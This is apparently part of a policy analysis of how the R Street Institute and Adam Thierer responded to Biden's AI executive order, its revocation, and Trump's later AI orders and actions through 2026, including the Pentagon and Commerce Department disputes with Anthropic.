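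Any influence on the repeal is much harder to show. After the hearing, the House Oversight Committee's majority wrote in its *Hearing Wrap Up* (2024) that the order "threatens to hinder American leadership in AI development," which resembles the platform's "hinders AI Innovation." But "hinder" is an ordinary word, and the platform's passage on the order has none of Thierer's more distinctive phrases, such as "regulatory cage." No known account credits him or anyone else at R Street with writing the platform or the revocation.

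The dates also make it less likely that R Street influenced the repeal. Trump promised to repeal the order before the lawsuit, the attorneys general's letter and Thierer's testimony, so only the October analysis and the early press coverage could have affected his promise. The reason he gave in Iowa was censorship, which was not Thierer's main concern.

Trump also had his own reasons to revoke the order and could easily have done so without any campaign against it. New presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders, and Sinofsky pointed out in November 2023 that both Trump and Biden had done so on their first day in office. On his first day back, Trump revoked 78 Biden policies in a single document, including the AI order, according to DLA Piper's *White House AI executive order sets its sights on free market innovation* (2025).

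Party politics explains the platform's second reason, about "Radical Leftwing ideas," better than R Street's work does. Elon Musk, a close adviser to Trump after the election, opposed what he saw as "woke" AI. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed an order to develop AI "free from ideological bias" (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*).

Technology investors used donations as well as arguments. In late 2023 Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, promised that the firm would donate to support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. His partner Marc Andreessen gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign, according to The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*. Fortune (2024) reported that JD Vance, Trump's running mate, had ties to Silicon Valley figures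 who wanted to limit AI regulation. Vance joined the ticket seven months after Trump promised at the Iowa rally to repeal the order, so his influence better explains why Trump kept the promise than why he made it.

R Street probably made the repeal easier to defend by giving Republicans a case based on innovation and the limits of presidential power. Trump would very likely have revoked the order anyway.

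## How did R Street greet the revocation, and has it judged Trump's AI orders by the same standard?

Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025 but did not sign a replacement that day. Agencies paused the AI work they had begun under Biden's order and waited for instructions.

The instructions came on 23 January in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence," which made "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy. The White House was to review work done under the Biden order, and agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that goal. The order also called for an AI action plan within 180 days and a rewrite of the budget office's memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The Associated Press' *Trump signs executive order on developing artificial intelligence 'free from ideological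 bias'* (2025) noted that the order did not identify which existing policies were the barriers.

### Thierer's analysis of January 2025

In a response the R Street Institute published that week, Thierer wrote that Trump had "rightly hit the reset button" and put AI policy back on "a more sensible and constitutional footing." He said Biden had encouraged agencies to think ambitiously about regulating AI, while Trump was limiting what they could do.

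Thierer called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based." He based this mainly on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a separate, earlier White House document that opens with a list of harms from automated systems. He had praised parts of the order itself in 2023.

Thierer mainly recommended returning to a memo that the budget office had issued in January 2020, during Trump's first term, writing, "If it ain't broke, don't fix it." In the memo, the office told agencies to avoid a "precautionary approach" to AI and to consider not issuing new rules. If agencies saw a need to act, they were to consider voluntary frameworks, guidance for particular industries and pilot programs.

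The 2020 memo could not simply replace Biden's, however, because it was about how agencies regulate private companies' AI. Biden's budget office had issued memos on the government's own use of AI, in March 2024, and on its AI purchases, in October 2024. Thierer described the Biden memos as encouragement to "micromanage AI developments." That is a poor description of rules for the government's own software, though the purchasing memo could have influenced what companies built.

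He expected the AI Safety Institute to be harder to deal with. Before the repeal, he had called its future unclear in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to repeal Biden's AI executive order*, because Biden's order had led to the institute's creation without specifically listing it. In January he noted that some people in Congress and industry wanted such a body, especially to negotiate with similar institutes abroad. He thought Trump should insist that Congress authorize it and define its powers.

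That advice was consistent with Thierer's March 2024 testimony, in which he warned that a later president could undo the Biden order "with the stroke of a pen." But a later president could cancel Executive Order 14179 just as easily, and Thierer did not mention this in January. Apart from the institute, the policy he praised rested only on presidential instructions.

### The critics, and what the revocation changed

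Alondra Nelson, who was acting head of the White House science office under Biden, condemned the repeal in the Center for American Progress' *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*. She asked whether it had been too much to expect developers to be open about their safety tests, called the repeal "payback to Silicon Valley billionaires," and said it would leave the public unprotected.

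Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit, reacted more calmly. Its director, Eric Gastfriend, said in MacKenzie's *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order* that Trump still had a "strong foundation" to build on, including an AI order from his first term. He later called Executive Order 14179 a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy.

Nelson was right that Trump ended the reporting mandate without a substitute. But "unprotected" overstates the immediate loss, because the regular reports had never begun.

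The order had also given tasks to more than 50 federal bodies. Many of these tasks were studies, reports and internal guidance, and MacKenzie wrote that agencies had largely completed them before the revocation. The law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) adds that, according to the Biden administration, agencies had met their goals except for a few deadlines that fell in 2025. Trump at first left in place two orders Biden had signed in January 2025, one on data centers and one on cybersecurity.

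The Trump administration also kept the AI Safety Institute, but restructured it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, describes this as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security. In 2026, without waiting for the law that Thierer had wanted, the Commerce Department announced agreements under which CAISI would test leading developers' models before release. The government thus regained, through voluntary agreements, some of the information that Biden had tried to require.

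### The "woke AI" order of July 2025

R Street had complained that Biden's order did Congress's job and would hold back innovation. Both complaints were reasons to oppose that order. Some of Trump's orders instead used presidential power to reduce regulation, so R Street's response to them can show which complaint mattered more.

The order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," was not one of those. It required the language models the government buys to be free from "top-down ideological bias" and to follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." Trump issued it alongside his AI Action Plan, which R Street liked.

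The R Street Institute criticized the order as possible overreach that could undo some of the plan's benefits. It objected that neither "top-down" nor "bias" had a formal definition, so this administration and later ones could interpret the order as they pleased, and developers would face "a new minefield of speech-related concerns." It also noted that the plan called for NIST to delete "misinformation" and "climate change" from its risk framework, which contains neither.

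Thierer's 2023 warning about political preferences in government contracts fits Trump's order better than Biden's, because Trump's order made the viewpoint of a model's answers a condition of selling it to the government.

But R Street's criticism was mild. It said the order was unlikely to change the market because only contractors had to comply. Under Biden, Thierer had argued nearly the opposite about how far contract terms reach. R Street also called state laws against algorithmic discrimination, such as Colorado's, the "more serious" threat. It preferred another part of the Action Plan, which told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds and to limit funding if those rules might make the money less effective. That provision would also use federal money to influence AI policy without a new law.

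### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order to discourage state regulation of AI. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose money from a federal broadband program. The order also assigned tasks to the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

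In *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*, R Street called the order a "welcome development" and wrote that "President Trump is correct." One tracker had counted almost 1,200 AI bills, and R Street feared that small companies could not keep up with the resulting laws.

That summer, the House passed a ten-year pause on state AI rules, but the Senate removed it. R Street said Congress must eventually settle the matter and that Trump's order could limit the damage in the meantime. Nicol Turner Lee had defended Biden's order in much the same way at the 2024 hearing, where Thierer opposed it.

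The two cases do differ. Trump's order put no new duties on developers, and the task force would have to persuade judges that a state law was invalid. R Street also warned federal agencies not to expand their own authority without clear permission from Congress, and noted that states could still enforce general laws on consumer protection and civil rights.

The order's condition on broadband money is harder to defend. Congress had provided the money to extend internet access, but the order made some of it depend on a state's AI laws. R Street described this condition without objecting to it, although it said in the same statement that agencies must not "impose any new obligations on state and local governments." It also accepted a role for the FTC, even though Biden's encouragement of that agency had been one of Thierer's main worries in 2023. R Street seems to have cared more about whether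 an order reduced regulation than about whether Congress had approved it.

### The Pentagon's threat of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for using its models. The company would not allow the models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to use its software without its consent.

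Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I of the Act, which can compel a company to accept contracts, and called this "an enormous escalation" from the reports Biden had required. He also said Biden's precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI at all. That gives some support to critics who had worried about what Biden's use of the Act would lead to, although Title I had been in the law since 1950.

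R Street appears to have made no public statement on the DPA threat itself. But its president, Eli Lehrer, and its technology director, Mark Dalton, signed a 5 March letter to the leaders of the congressional armed services committees, printed in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026). The signers argued that the supply-chain law exists to keep out foreign adversaries and that using it to punish an American company was a "category error." They asked Congress to write rules for military AI and to restrict such designations. Samuel Hammond, who had praised Biden's reporting mandate, and the co-president of the progressive group Public Citizen also signed.

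The letter is good evidence that R Street's leaders would oppose a Republican administration over executive power. Its objection to coercing a company "under threat of commercial destruction" would apply equally to compulsion under the DPA. But the letter does not mention the DPA, and Thierer did not sign it. His first objection to Biden's order was its use of the DPA, so R Street's silence on a much harsher use of the same law is a notable gap.

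### The June 2026 order

In May 2026, the White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, then called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on fears that a voluntary review of new models could become a licensing system. Thierer had made the same argument about voluntary guidance under Biden.

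Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They argued that without it, the government would still seek access to models, but case by case and with no stable rules.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models." The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other "trusted partners," whom the government helps to choose. The May draft had allowed 90 days. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release.

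Thierer did not trust that assurance. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), he called the order a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" and referred to the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" around it. He feared that officials would use such an open-ended order to control other aspects of AI, including content. Senator Bernie Sanders had the opposite complaint, that a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

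### The Anthropic withdrawal

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

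Anthropic described the instruction as an "export controls directive" that cited national security authorities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish it, which made its legal basis hard for outsiders to check. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

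Thierer's response, first published by Politico, appears in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He saw a "vibe shift" in the administration, whose first priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic." He objected to "politically unfavored actors" having to withdraw models worldwide late on a Friday to satisfy people in government. He also said the vetting of advanced models was now clearly "not voluntary at all."

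That is wrong as a description of the June order's text. The Commerce Department acted under export controls. The voluntary framework did not exist yet, because officials had until 1 August to design it, so Anthropic can't have been punished for refusing to join.

It is much stronger as a description of the pressure on developers. Section 3(c) limits only what Section 3 authorizes, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. A company deciding whether to let the government examine a model now knows that the Commerce Department can force the model off the market by other means. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that Congress consider how the Anthropic suspension might affect companies' compliance with the framework.

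### How the 2026 measures compare with Biden's mandate

The June order and the Anthropic directive were separate measures, so the table lists them separately.

| | Biden's reporting mandate | June 2026 order | Directive of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 705 of the DPA | The president's general authority, with no specific statute behind the framework | Export controls, in an unpublished letter |
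| Who it covers | Developers above a public computing threshold, and owners of very large clusters | Developers of models that the NSA designates with a classified test | Anthropic |
| What it asks for | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days before partners get it | An end to access by foreign nationals |
| If a developer refuses | Possible civil and criminal penalties, but no power to block the model | No penalty in the order | Possible penalties under export law |

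Trump's framework is formally voluntary, but under it the government asks developers for the model itself, which reveals more than the reports Biden's order required. Companies could work out in advance whether Biden's mandate applied to them, whereas under Trump's order they have to ask the government whether their model is covered.

The directive went furthest, keeping two models from customers until the government had finished reviewing them. Thierer's phrase "guilty until proven innocent" therefore describes it better than it described Biden's order.

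By October 2026 the administration had not published the voluntary framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and says it remained unclear which models it covered. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the June order as typical of Trump's preference for broad executive discretion over ordinary rules. Thierer's complaints about the order were similar, so on this subject he held Trump to much the same standard as Biden.

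### R Street's position in autumn 2026

R Street's later writing returned to opponents on the left and in the states. On 28 September 2026, the institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism*, by Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman, attacked a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Thierer and Thielman called it an "unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech." Because this was a proposed law, they were objecting to government control of AI itself, whether or not Congress approved it.

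After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, R Street's technology staff set out their expectations in *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026). Thierer predicted investigations and subpoenas rather than a comprehensive AI law. Without such a law, states would be free to add to their "growing patchwork" of rules. He did not mention the June order or the Anthropic directive in his entry.

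Thielman did criticize the administration's use of national security powers, but over a different technology. He wrote that the FCC's bans on foreign-made routers and other equipment were disruptive and had little connection to their stated security purpose. He supported a bill that would make the commission explain to Congress the specific threat before adding equipment to its list.
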